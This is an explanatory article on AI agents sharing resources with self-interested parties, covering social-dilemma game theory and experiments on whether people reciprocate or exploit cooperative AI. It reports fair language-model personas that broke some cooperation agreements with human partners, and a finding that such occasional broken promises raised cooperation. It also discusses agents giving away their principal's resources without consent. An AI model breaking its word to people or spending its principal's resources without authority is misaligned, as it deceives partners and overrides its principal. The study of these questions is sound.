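# Cooperative AI agents sharing resources with self-interested people and agents

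## What does it mean for an AI agent to share?

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that plans and carries out tasks for someone. Many of these tasks draw on things that other people and agents also want. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), a study of how language-model agents act when a group faces a common risk, lists budgets, computing capacity and common resources as examples. An agent is cooperative if it accepts a loss, for itself or for the person it acts for, so that others gain more. A self-interested agent, which can be a person or a program, chooses whatever benefits it most. A group that contains both is called a mixed population.

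*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for Australia's industry department, describes an organisation that gives a team of agents a fixed pool of credits for calls to a software service. The pool refills once a day. Each agent finishes its own job sooner by using credits freely, and none has a reason to save them. The credits run out well before the reset and every job stalls, including those of agents that used little. If one agent caps its own use, its job runs more slowly in the morning and probably still stalls in the afternoon, because the others use the credits it saved. Reid and colleagues expect the same between organisations: if one tells its agents to use less of a shared supply, rivals that give no such instruction will soon take more of it. These incentives depend on the kind of sharing involved.

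People use "share" for at least three acts. An agent can contribute to a public good, such as a cleaned river, which benefits even those who don't contribute. It can limit its use of a common-pool resource, such as a fishery or the pool of credits, which anyone can draw on and overuse depletes. Or it can give way when two parties want the same stretch of road or the same place in a queue. Game theory has a standard model for each. In all three, a self-interested party does best by not cooperating if the other party cooperates. If the other party doesn't cooperate, the self-interested party still does best by giving nothing in the first model and taking all it can in the second, but in the third it does best by giving way.

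### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest model has two players. In the story told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and invites each to confess. Whatever the partner does, confessing shortens a robber's own sentence, yet both do better if both stay silent. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the partner, and confessing as defecting. With points in place of prison terms, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first in each cell):

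| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the most, taking the other players' choices as fixed. If the other player cooperates, defecting gives 5 and cooperating gives 3. If the other player defects, defecting gives 1 and cooperating gives 0. Defecting is therefore the best response to either choice. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which every player is already making a best response, so nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. The only Nash equilibrium in this game is mutual defection, which gives each player 1, although mutual cooperation would give each player 3. Games like this, in which each player gains by not cooperating but all do better if all cooperate, are called social dilemmas.

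The argument depends only on the order of the four payoffs, which from highest to lowest are temptation (5), reward (3), mutual punishment (1) and the lone cooperator's payoff (0). Whether a cooperative agent does any good also depends on their sizes. With these numbers, an agent that cooperates against a defector instead of defecting loses 1 point and gives the other player 4, so the pair's total rises from 2 to 5. This fits the definition in *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation*, a review of research on reputation, of cooperation as an act in which the actor gives something up and someone else gains more.

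Other numbers in the same order, such as 5, 4, 3 and 0, do not fit it. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but a lone cooperator now gives up 3 points so that a defector can gain 2, and the total falls from 6 to 5. Such cases are ruled out if the punishment payoff must be no more than the average of the temptation and lone-cooperator payoffs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, nobody is known to include this condition in the definition of the game. So an agent that always picks the move labelled "cooperate" can make the group poorer when it is among defectors, and it would then not be cooperative in the sense used here.

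### Contributing to a public good

The linear public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Each of *n* players starts with the same endowment and puts some, all or none of it into a pot. An organiser multiplies the pot by *m* and splits the result equally among all the players, including those who put in nothing:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + (*m* ÷ *n*) × (sum of all contributions)

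Each unit a player puts in the pot returns *m* units to the group, of which the giver gets *m* ÷ *n*. When *m* is between 1 and *n*, a contribution benefits the group but leaves the giver worse off, which makes the game a social dilemma.

Suppose five players hold 10 units each and the organiser triples the pot. If players either give everything or give nothing, the outcomes are these:

| Number who give | Each giver ends with | Each free rider ends with | Total |
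|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | 6 | 16 | 70 |
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 90 |
| 3 | 18 | 28 | 110 |
| 4 | 24 | 34 | 130 |
| 5 | 30 | – | 150 |

A free rider takes a share of the benefit without contributing. Suppose five players each have 10 units, and anything they put into a shared pot is tripled and split equally among them. If nobody gives, each player ends with 10. If one player gives all 10 units, the pot becomes 30 and everyone receives 6, so the giver ends with 6 and the four free riders end with 16 each. The group's total rises from 50 to 70, but the giver loses 4. If all five give everything, each ends with 30.

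How much a giver loses depends on the comparison. A giver always ends up 4 worse off than if it had given nothing, however many others give, so giving nothing is the only Nash equilibrium. Compared with a group in which nobody gives, a lone giver is also 4 worse off, but two givers are each 2 better off (12 against 10), even with three free riders in the group. A cooperative agent in this game therefore needs only one partner to leave its principal better off than in a group of pure free riders. With a smaller multiplier, it would need more partners.

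Whether an agent is sharing in this game also depends on who counts as "others". *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) uses a version with two pots. One doubles contributions and pays out only to the giver's own group. The other multiplies them by 1.5 and pays out to all ten players across both groups. An agent that puts everything into its own group's pot is generous to its teammates but free rides on the other group, so it would be misleading to call it cooperative without saying towards whom.

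### Holding back from a common pool

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a paper on language-model agents that share an energy supply, describes common-pool resources as shared by many users, able to renew themselves over time and hard to fence off. Fisheries, aquifers and pastures are the usual examples. The link to artificial agents is older than language models. According to the same paper, Turner argued in 1993 that programs sharing a limited resource could reproduce the structure of an overgrazed common.

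Kumar and colleagues reduce the problem to a single formula. Ten players share a pool of 100 units, and each may take up to 10. Whatever remains triples in value and goes to all ten in equal shares:

payoff = own take + 3 × (100 − everyone's take) ÷ 10

An agent that takes one more unit gains 1 and loses 0.3 from its share of the remainder, so taking the maximum is the best response whatever the others do. The other nine lose 0.3 each, or 2.7 together. If all ten take the maximum, nothing remains and each ends with 10, whereas each would end with 30 if they all took nothing. If one takes nothing and the other nine take the maximum, it ends with 3 and they end with 13 each, for a total of 120 instead of the 100 they would have if all ten took the maximum.

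This is the public goods game again. If "units left in the pool" is changed to "units given to the pot", the formula describes ten players with 10 units each and a multiplier of three. Restraint and contribution are therefore mathematically equivalent, but real commons differ from the formula in ways that matter for a cooperative agent.

The formula caps each player's take at 10, so nobody can take the units that a restrained agent leaves behind. If the cap is removed and a self-interested neighbour takes 20, the restrained agent ends with 0, the neighbour with 20 and the other eight with 10 each. The total is back at 100, so the agent's sacrifice benefits whoever takes the units first and does nothing for the resource. An agent that caps its spending of credits is in this situation, and the warning from Reid and colleagues applies most strongly here.

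The total payoff may also be highest when some agents still use the shared resource. In a well-known 1968 article, Garrett Hardin describes herdsmen who share an open pasture, each with a reason to add another cow. A pasture can feed a few cows with almost no damage, and a pasture with no cows is of little use to a herdsman. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes from a model of this kind that total payoff peaks well before everyone abstains, and that the temptation to graze grows as more herdsmen hold back, since only those who graze get much out of a healthy pasture. An agent that always abstains can therefore leave value unused, and it increases others' reward for overuse.

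Time also matters, because a fish caught today leaves no offspring next year. Economists have modelled this since at least 1980. *Draining the Energy Commons* credits Dutta and Sundaram with the result that users who each choose for themselves can fall short of the best total without exhausting the stock, so a fishery that still has fish may still be badly shared.

### Giving way

Two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends. Each would like the other to stop, and the worst outcome for both is that neither does. Game theorists call this chicken. One set of payoffs is:

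| | Other gives way | Other goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Give way** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Go** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

The payoffs in chicken have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma, except that the worst one comes from the crash instead of from cooperating alone. A driver's best response therefore depends on what the other driver does. Going is better if the other gives way (7 against 6), and giving way is better if the other goes (2 against 0). There are two Nash equilibria in which each driver makes a definite choice, and in both, one driver goes and the other waits.

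Giving way is therefore often no sacrifice. An agent that stops for a driver who was never going to stop scores 2 points more than if it had kept going, so a wholly self-interested agent would also stop. Giving way is cooperative in the strict sense only when the other driver would have stopped. The agent then gives up 1 point (scoring 6 instead of 7), and the other driver gains 4.

The larger disadvantage comes from being predictable. Accounts of chicken often describe a driver who visibly disables the steering wheel, so that the other driver's only sensible option is to swerve. A machine that everyone knows will stop has made the opposite commitment, and the best response to it is always to go. The human driver then gets 7 points, the machine's passenger gets 2, and nobody crashes. Two drivers who cannot predict each other may instead play the game's third equilibrium, in which each goes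 at random one time in three. They crash in one meeting out of nine and average about 4.7 points each. With these payoffs, the machine's predictability barely changes the total (9 against about 9.3) but makes the division much less equal.

### Unconditional and conditional cooperators

The cooperative agent has so far been an unconditional cooperator, meaning that it cooperates whatever the others do. A conditional cooperator cooperates only if others do or have done so, so it needs to be able to observe or predict their behaviour. The difference shows once the same players meet repeatedly.

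In ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player who always defects against an unconditional cooperator scores 50 points, and one who always cooperates scores 30. Suppose the agent instead cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Constant defection now scores only 14, with 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, while constant cooperation still scores 30. Cooperation is therefore the better of these two strategies against the conditional agent, though a player who knows which round is the last can do slightly better by defecting in it. Exploitation means choosing not to cooperate while expecting the other party to cooperate. A player can gain a lot by exploiting the unconditional agent but very little by exploiting the conditional one. Only experiments can show whether people do exploit a cooperative machine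 when they can.

Making cooperation conditional also has a drawback. A conditional cooperator placed among four committed free riders in the five-player game soon stops giving. It then keeps its 10 units instead of ending with 6, but the group's total falls from 70 back to 50. When an agent stops giving to a group, everyone in it loses, including any other player who was still giving.

An observer can easily confuse conditional and unconditional cooperators, because two agents of either kind cooperate without interruption when they play each other. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* gives a further reason for caution with language models. Instructions that state a group target and a number of rounds practically suggest an equal split of the burden, and an agent that merely reproduces this split will look cooperative on the usual measures. To learn what an agent's cooperation depends on, a tester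 has to change the incentives or the partners and see whether its behaviour changes.

### The total and its division

Total welfare is the sum of all parties' payoffs, so two outcomes can have the same total but divide it very differently. In the five-player game, a lone giver raises the total to 70, with 6 for itself and 16 for each of the others. If every player instead gives 2 units, the pot of 10 becomes 30, and each player receives 6 on top of the 8 they kept. The total is again 70, but everyone ends with 14, which is 8 more than the lone giver received.

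Economists often use a weaker standard, the Pareto optimum, an outcome in which nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. This standard doesn't settle the division either. Four givers and one free rider form a Pareto optimum in this game, because the free rider gets 34 and would get only 30 by giving too.

Adding up payoffs also assumes that a unit is worth the same to everyone. This is harmless when tallying credits or minutes of delay, but less so when one party loses a unit it needed for urgent work and another gains units it uses for convenience. The basic prisoner's dilemma only requires each player to rank the outcomes, but any claim that a cooperative agent raises total welfare depends on comparing how much the gains and losses matter to different parties.

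### Who pays

A person who lets another car go first gives up their own time. But an AI agent usually acts for a principal, a person or organisation, and its payoffs are the principal's. When the agent is the only one to give, the principal loses the 4 units and may never have agreed to the gift.

A principal also can't assume that the agent shares its view of how much to give. Reid and colleagues point out that a language-model agent may overlook the health of a shared resource entirely unless its instructions mention it, and that even an agent with such instructions may weigh present use against future supply differently than the principal intended. They are concerned with overuse, but the same mismatch could also make an agent more generous than its principal wants.

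Which behaviour counts as generous also depends on how many agents the principal has in the game. Each unit put into the five-player pot returns 0.6 to each player, so a principal with one agent loses 0.4 on every unit it gives. A principal with two of the five agents gets back 1.2 per unit, and if both agents give everything, it ends with 24 instead of 20 even when the other three players give nothing. The organisation in the credits example owns all the agents and the pool, so it loses nothing overall when its agents show restraint, and an agent that spends freely is failing its own principal. When the agents belong to different organisations, the same restraint moves resources from one principal to others, and the principal would presumably want to make that decision itself.

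## Do people return an AI agent's cooperation?

In most two-player experiments, people cooperate less with an AI agent than with another person, although they expect about the same cooperation from both. The gap is large in some games and almost absent in others, and it also varies by country and by how the partner is labeled. This variation gives some evidence about why people take advantage of a machine.

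### One game, played once

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 1,975 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Participants played a single game against an anonymous person or an AI agent, and they knew which. The agent was very simple. It cooperated as often as people had when they played each other, so participants faced the same odds with either kind of partner and only the partner's description differed.

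The clearest result comes from the Trust game. The first player can end the game, which gives each player 30 points, or cooperate and leave the outcome to the second player. The second player then chooses between giving each player 70 points and taking 100 points while the first player gets nothing. Among second players whose partner had cooperated, 75% chose the equal split when the partner was human and 34% when the partner was an AI.

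At that rate, the agent lost points on average by cooperating. A first player who cooperates gets 70 points if the partner returns the favour and nothing otherwise, which averages about 53 points if 75% of partners return it and about 24 if 34% do. Ending the game at once guarantees 30. Cooperating still raises the pair's total from 60 points to at least 100, even though the agent's own average falls.

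The other games produced smaller gaps, or none:

| Game and role | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a person to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 74% | 78% | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% | 67% | 70% |
| Stag Hunt | 86% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
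| Reciprocity, last move | 43% | 22% | – | – |

People's rates of cooperation with an AI and with a person differ clearly only where a player can profit by defecting against a cooperator. In Stag Hunt, two cooperators get 100 points each and a defector gets 50 whatever the partner does, so anyone who expects cooperation would earn less by defecting. The first player in the Trust game also cannot exploit the other player. In both cases, people cooperated with the AI about as often as with a person, but those who cooperated with the AI were more likely to give a selfish reason and less likely to mention mutual benefit.

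In the Trust game, a first player who expects an equal split earns more by cooperating, so the second player may see the move as self-interest and feel no obligation to return it. Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game to address this. In it, the partner takes a risk for the participant's sake and can gain nothing extra by it. The participant then chooses whether to split four stars equally or keep them all (each star was worth $0.50). Participants were half as likely to split the stars with an AI partner as with a person, although only about 50 in each group reached this stage.

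The evidence is much stronger for the Trust game than for the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. For those two games, the researchers used one-sided tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction, and neither gap would quite pass the usual 5% threshold in a two-sided test. The gap in the Trust game would pass easily, and it appeared again when the researchers repeated it with two new descriptions of the AI. The repeat of chicken was less clear because more people cooperated than before. The researchers attributed this partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution and goodwill during the COVID-19 pandemic.

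### Exploitation or distrust

A player who defects may want the extra money or fear that the partner will defect too. To separate these motives, Karpus and colleagues asked participants to predict the partner's move as well as choose their own. Defecting after predicting cooperation counts as exploitation, while someone who defects after predicting defection may be protecting themselves.

The predictions in the table did not differ significantly between human and AI partners. The researchers had thought that participants might expect less cooperation from a machine, because earlier research had found that people mistrust forecasting algorithms. But participants who predicted cooperation were less likely to cooperate themselves when their partner was an AI. In the prisoner's dilemma, 71% of them cooperated with a person and 54% with an AI. In chicken, the figures were 73% and 57%.

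Chicken provides a second check, because in that game a player who distrusts the other has a reason to give way. If distrust of machines explained the results, people would have given way to the AI more often than to a person, but they did so less often.

Participants' predictions don't always show why they defected, since someone who defects in the prisoner's dilemma while predicting defection may be selfish, wary or both. But predictions can show differences that cooperation rates don't. In *AI's assigned gender affects human-AI cooperation*, Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri (2025) had 402 participants play the prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and as male, female, non-binary or without a gender. Participants cooperated with 50.7% of human partners and 47.8% of AI partners, a difference that chance could explain. But when they defected, they had predicted cooperation from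 29.9% of the human partners and 41.1% of the AI partners. As a share of all choices, exploitation, meaning defection by people who expected cooperation, was about 15% with humans and about 21% with AI. Defection by people who expected defection was about 35% with humans and about 31% with AI.

The gender labels changed behaviour more than the AI label did. Participants cooperated with 58.6% of partners labelled female and 39.7% of those labelled male. They defected against "male" partners mostly because they expected defection, whereas nearly half of the defections against "female" partners were exploitation. Exploitation accounted for the largest share of defections when the partner was a "female" AI. Only the female label showed a significant gap in cooperation between human and AI partners (p = 0.038), which is weak evidence because it was one of four comparisons. Female participants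 cooperated almost equally with humans and AI (52.9% and 51.9%), while male participants cooperated somewhat less with AI (47.9% and 42.7%).

### When the game repeats

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2021) found in *The "Human Factor" in Prisoner's Dilemma Cooperation* that people cooperated less with an AI agent than with other people in a repeated game, even though the agent could retaliate in later rounds. They had trained the AI on earlier sessions between people so that it would play as people do. Participants started each task with similar expectations of human and AI partners, but over the rounds of the repeated game, cooperation ranged from 60% to 80% with people and from 20% to 40% with the AI.

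A later experiment, *Exploiting the machine* (Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025), again used an agent that played as a person would, this time on behalf of a real person. In one-shot games, participants were as likely to cooperate with the agent as with a human partner, but in repeated games they were less likely to cooperate with the agent. Participants who expected their partner to cooperate were also more likely to exploit the agent than a human.

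The lack of a one-shot gap conflicts with Karpus and colleagues' result. Perhaps participants held back because the agent was playing for a person, or perhaps people in a laboratory behave differently from online workers. The one-shot gap in the prisoner's dilemma may also be small enough for some studies to miss, since the original finding was borderline. The repeated-game gap comes partly from repetition itself. An agent that copies human play tends to answer defection with defection, so a few early defections can lead to a lasting difference.

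Neither experiment shows what would happen if people didn't know they were playing a machine. Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency-Efficiency Tradeoff in Human-Machine Cooperation*. They had 698 people play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a bot, and misled roughly half of each group about which it was. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation, forgives some lapses and punishes prolonged defection.

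Regardless of the label, participants cooperated slightly more with bots (46%) than with people (41%). Cooperation between people declined during the game, while cooperation with the bot stayed steady. But participants who thought they were playing a bot cooperated about 10 percentage points less, whether or not they were right. Participants therefore cooperated more with a bot that passed as a person than with a real person. They cooperated less with a bot that disclosed it was a bot, until late in the game, when cooperation between people had fallen to about the same level.

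The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, even after the partner had cooperated. Participants who cooperated more with the bot earned more (a correlation of 0.58), as expected against a partner that punishes defection. Their reluctance to cooperate with the bot therefore looks more like prejudice than shrewd exploitation, although their choices alone, without their predictions of what the bot would do, can't show whether they distrusted it or hoped to take advantage of it. The researchers told another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot as if it were human, but these participants behaved much like those who hadn't received the advice.

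The S++ bot initially sets its expected payoff to the payoff from mutual cooperation. It lowers this expected payoff when a partner defects, which makes it less likely to try for cooperation again. The expected payoff fell further when participants knew that S++ was a bot. An agent that learns from its partners may therefore become less cooperative because people treated it as a machine.

### Guilt, and a comparison with Japan

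Karpus and colleagues (2021) also asked participants how they felt about the outcome. Those who took all four stars in the Reciprocity game felt significantly less guilty if their partner was an AI. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025), in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, looked for the same pattern in Japan, where 600 people played the Trust game or the prisoner's dilemma in mid-2021. They compared the results with those of 604 Americans from the original study.

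In the Trust game, 66% of Japanese second players returned a person's cooperation and 56% returned an AI's. In the United States, 75% returned a person's cooperation and 34% returned an AI's. In the prisoner's dilemma, the Japanese rates were 41% with people and 42% with AI. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 0.7 on average, and those who had exploited a person rated it at 1.5. Japanese participants felt about equally guilty in both cases, averaging 2.5 after exploiting an AI.

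The data don't establish the abstract's claim that exploitation of cooperative agents is "absent in Japan". Across the two games combined, 69% of players who could exploit a cooperative partner cooperated with people and 61% with AI. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real gap of this size. There is better evidence that the gap is smaller in Japan than in the United States, although it comes mainly from the Trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma alone, the difference between the countries wasn't significant among players who expected cooperation. The two samples also date from different times, and the repeat of the Chicken game suggests that cooperation could shift during the pandemic.

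### Why people exploit a machine

The guilt ratings fit the behaviour well. Americans felt less guilty about exploiting machines than humans and exploited machines more, while people in Japan felt similarly guilty about exploiting either and treated them more alike. Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues also found that decisions were less emotional with an AI partner, and attributed the gap in their first experiment to a lack of empathy. But participants rated their guilt after they had played, and no experiment manipulated guilt to see whether behaviour changed. Someone who has already decided that a machine's losses don't count would exploit it and feel no guilt, so the lack of guilt could be a result of that decision rather than the cause of the exploitation.

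People can also resent unfair treatment by machines. Dolan (2026), in *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*, reports experiments in which more than 6,000 participants gave up money to punish unfair machines as often as unfair humans. BlueSky Education's *People act more rationally when interacting with AI, new research finds*, a press release on work by Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, suggests the opposite. Their participants could accept 10 cents out of a dollar or reject the offer and leave both sides with nothing, and they accepted more often when they believed the offer came from an AI. These findings are hard to reconcile, because rejecting an unfair offer is also a way of paying to punish someone. Neither directly contradicts the guilt findings, since a person can resent unfair treatment by a machine without feeling bad about treating it unfairly.

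Fear of retaliation can't explain the gap in one-shot games between strangers, where neither a person nor a machine can retaliate. It can't explain the gap in the 2019 experiment either, because the bot punished prolonged defection and the researchers changed only what participants believed about it. Participants might have assumed at first that a bot wouldn't retaliate, but they had 50 rounds to learn otherwise. A milder version of this explanation is harder to rule out. Karpus and colleagues (2021) note that drivers may cooperate to avoid angry looks, which a self-driving car can't give. Anonymous partners can't give them either, but people may carry the habit over from daily life.

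People may also take a machine's points because nobody needs them, but that can't be the whole explanation. The agent in the second experiment by Barreda-Tarrazona and colleagues played on behalf of a real person, and participants still exploited it in the repeated games. Exploitation in the Trust game also persisted in a version of the original study in which the AI earned money for an institution. Japanese participants cooperated with an AI even though its points benefited nobody. However, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its payoff determined what another person received. Comparisons between studies are risky. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, a review of the instructions in more than 160 studies, found drastic differences in how experimenters set up a machine's payoffs and what they told participants about them.

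Social distance, the idea that people care less about a distant partner's payoff, is the hardest explanation to test. In earlier research, people often cooperated less with members of another group because they expected less cooperation in return. Karpus and colleagues (2021) found no such drop in expectations, so ordinary distrust of outsiders doesn't explain their results. They also used the Stag Hunt game to test whether people want to beat machines. A competitive player would accept 50 points to leave the machine with nothing, but few people did. Neither result rules out social distance, which would produce the observed pattern. In *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, Kube (2026) measured social distance in a group game. Participants saw group members who might consult an AI as more distant and cooperated less, but they also expected lower contributions, so the effect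 of distance alone remains unclear.

Karpus and colleagues suggest a further reason, which none of these designs tests. People may cooperate with each other because each gives something up for the other. If they think a machine only follows its programming, they may see no sacrifice in its cooperation and feel they owe it nothing in return.

### Small stakes, particular samples and older agents

The amounts at stake were small. A second player who exploited the AI in the American Trust game gained 30 points, or $0.60. With larger sums, people might be more careful, or more tempted to exploit the AI. Many participants were online workers, and Karpus and colleagues (2021) cite evidence that workers on Mechanical Turk favour one another. If participants assumed their anonymous human partners were fellow workers, this favouritism may explain some of the gap.

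Most of these agents were also far simpler than current chatbots, and participants in the one-shot games couldn't talk to them. Conversation may make a difference. In *When communicative AIs are cooperative actors* (2022), about 60% to 80% of participants cooperated with a partner that proposed cooperation and kept its word, whether the partner was human or AI. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) also allowed communication and tested selfish, cooperative and fair language-model agents, but only the fair ones drew as much cooperation as people did. Karpus and colleagues describe an experiment by Whiting and colleagues in which a robot that spoke to its partners achieved more efficient cooperation than people did with each other, but people still cooperated less with the robot than with other people.

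*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) is the closest test of a current system. In it, 126 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a chatbot based on GPT-5.2. Some chatted with it before every round and others only before the first round of each game. Cooperation was high, and at first comparable to the level between people. But the figures for play between people came from an earlier experiment with 108 participants, so the two groups may have differed in more than their partners.

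Disclosure still seems to matter with language models. In *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games*, Petrova (2026) reports that people are less trusting, fair and cooperative when an AI makes decisions on another person's behalf. When they aren't sure whether an AI is involved, they behave as usual.

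## Does a fair agent do better than one that always gives?

Unlike an agent that always gives, an agent that stops giving when a partner takes advantage of it can make exploitation unprofitable, if the two are likely enough to meet again. In one experiment, people cooperated more with a fair language-model agent than with a generous one. But no participant met the same partner twice, so the threat of losing future cooperation can't explain the result.

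### When the threat to stop is enough

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma, and after each round there is a fixed chance *δ* (delta) that they play another. A player scores *T* for exploiting a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, and *S* for cooperating while the other defects. In the earlier example these were 5, 3, 1 and 0. The agent follows a rule called grim trigger, cooperating until its partner defects and then defecting for the rest of the game.

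A partner who always cooperates with this agent gets *R* in every round. Each later round counts for less, because it may never happen:

*R* + *δR* + *δ*²*R* + … = *R* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

A partner who defects gets *T* once. After that the agent never cooperates again, so the partner's best reply is to keep defecting, which pays *P* in each later round:

*T* + *δP* + *δ*²*P* + … = *T* + *δP* ÷ (1 − *δ*)

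Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by 1 − *δ* gives *R* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*T* + *δP*, which rearranges to:

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*T* − *P*)

With payoffs of 5, 3 and 1, the chance of another round must be at least one half for the partner to do as well by cooperating as by defecting. Defecting later doesn't help the partner, because the comparison is the same in every round.

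Against an unconditional cooperator, a partner who defects gets *T* in every round instead of only the first. The total is *T* ÷ (1 − *δ*), compared with *R* ÷ (1 − *δ*) for cooperating. The partner therefore does better by defecting, however likely another round is, and the advantage grows with the expected length of the game. *Algorithmic Cooperation* (Kasberger, Martin and colleagues, 2026) notes that always cooperating is never an equilibrium strategy in the repeated game, while grim trigger can be.

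Under grim trigger, one mistaken defection ends cooperation for good. Tit-for-tat, the copying strategy from the earlier ten-round example, punishes less, so it needs a higher chance of another round to deter defection. A partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 and then 0 from it, instead of 3 and 3. Alternating is unprofitable only if *δ* is at least (*T* − *R*) ÷ (*R* − *S*), or two thirds with these payoffs. Two tit-for-tat players can also keep retaliating after a single mistake. Kasberger and colleagues point to a rule that avoids this, win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same choice in the previous round.

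### Cooperative, selfish and fair personas

*Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* compared three versions of GPT-4 in an experiment with 1,152 students in China. The cooperative agent was instructed to maximise its partner's payoff as well as its own, and the selfish agent to care only about its own. The fair agent was instructed to maximise its own payoff but also to care about fairness, while putting its own benefit somewhat ahead of its partner's.

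Participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, each with a new partner. Before choosing, the two players sent each other two messages each. Mutual cooperation paid 70 points each and mutual defection 40, while a lone defector got 80 and left the cooperator with 10. Half of the participants knew whether their partners were humans or "intelligent machines". Their results were as follows:

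| Partner | Participants' cooperation compared with human pairs | Rounds with an agreement to cooperate | Agreements participants broke | Agreements the agent broke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | – | 75.5% | 45.2% | – |
| Fair agent | 3.8 points lower | 87.5% | 56.8% | 9.6% |
| Cooperative agent | 16.9 points lower | 81.1% | 68.2% | 0% |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 points lower | 79.7% | 79.2% | 71.7% |

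Based on the agreement figures multiplied together, participants agreed to cooperate and then did so in about 41% of rounds with a human, 38% with a fair agent, 26% with a cooperative agent and 17% with a selfish one. Their overall cooperation rates were at least this high, since they could also cooperate without an agreement. The gap between human partners and fair agents could easily be due to chance, but the gap between fair and cooperative agents (13.1 points) was significant.

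The fair agent also earned more than the cooperative one, but less than it could have earned by defecting. In rounds with an agreement, the cooperative agent averaged about 29 points because more than two thirds of its partners broke the agreement and took 80 points. Based on the same breach rates, the fair agent averaged between 37 and 39 points, depending on how often both sides broke the same agreement. An agent that defected in all of these rounds would have received at least 40.

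The researchers attribute the fair agent's success to strong reciprocity, which means being willing to cooperate but ready to stop when others don't. People behave this way too, and the researchers argue that an agent that does the same seems less foreign and so leads people to apply ordinary social norms. The participants' guesses about one another fit this account. Those who played with fair agents expected the most cooperation from other participants, while those who played with cooperative agents were split over whether others would exploit the agents or reciprocate. These guesses predicted a participant's own cooperation better than any other measure in the survey.

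The condition derived above doesn't apply here, because participants had no chance of meeting the same partner again. A purely self-interested participant would have defected against all three agents. The fair agent's occasional defections should have made defecting slightly more attractive, since defecting gains 10 points against a cooperator and 30 against a defector. Participants may have thought of the ten machines as one system that would respond to how people treated it, but the experiment didn't test this.

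The size of the fair agent's advantage is uncertain for two reasons. First, among participants who knew what kind of partner they had, those with fair agents were in Xi'an and those with cooperative agents were in Kunming, so some of the 13-point gap may reflect differences between the students. The comparison between human partners and cooperative agents is more reliable because both groups were in Kunming. Second, when participants knew only that a partner might be a machine, the fair agent's lead over the cooperative one shrank to 4.1 points, which could easily be due to chance.

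The claim that a few broken promises help is weaker still. Human cooperation was highest when agents occasionally broke promises, but the researchers found this by pooling the three personas. The agents that never broke promises were mostly the cooperative ones, which also differed from the fair agents in other ways, including what they wrote. A proper test would vary only the number of broken promises.

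### The same partner for several rounds

In Anwar and Georgalos's experiment, each participant played seven games, and every round had an 80% chance of being followed by another with the same partner. The payoffs were 37, 30, 17 and 0, so the threat to stop cooperating can sustain cooperation if that chance is at least 35%. The experiment therefore met the repeated-game condition.

The experiment now has 234 participants. Of these, 126 chatted with GPT-5.2, 54 played against it without chatting, and 54 played one another with a chat before every round, so the comparison with human pairs no longer depends on an earlier experiment.

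| Partner and chat | Participants' cooperation | Both cooperated, games 1–3 | Both cooperated, games 5–7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no chat | 49% | 34% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before the first round | 84% | 79% | 83% |
| GPT-5.2, chat before every round | 85% | 83% | 82% |
| Human, chat before every round | 76% | 65% | 70% |

A single conversation at the start of each game raised cooperation by 35 percentage points, and further conversations added almost nothing. With a chat before every round, participants cooperated 8 points more with the chatbot than with a person, a borderline result (p = 0.051). The gap fell to 3 points in the last three games because cooperation between people rose slightly and cooperation with the chatbot stayed level. The two groups also played at different universities, so it is safest to conclude only that people who could talk to the chatbot cooperated with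 it about as much as with a person.

GPT-5.2 behaved much like a conditional cooperator. It cooperated in the first round of nearly every game, and tit-for-tat best described its later moves. In games without chat, the participant defected first in 99.6% of the cases where cooperation broke down. GPT-5.2 almost always punished the defection, for 2.4 rounds on average and often until the game ended.

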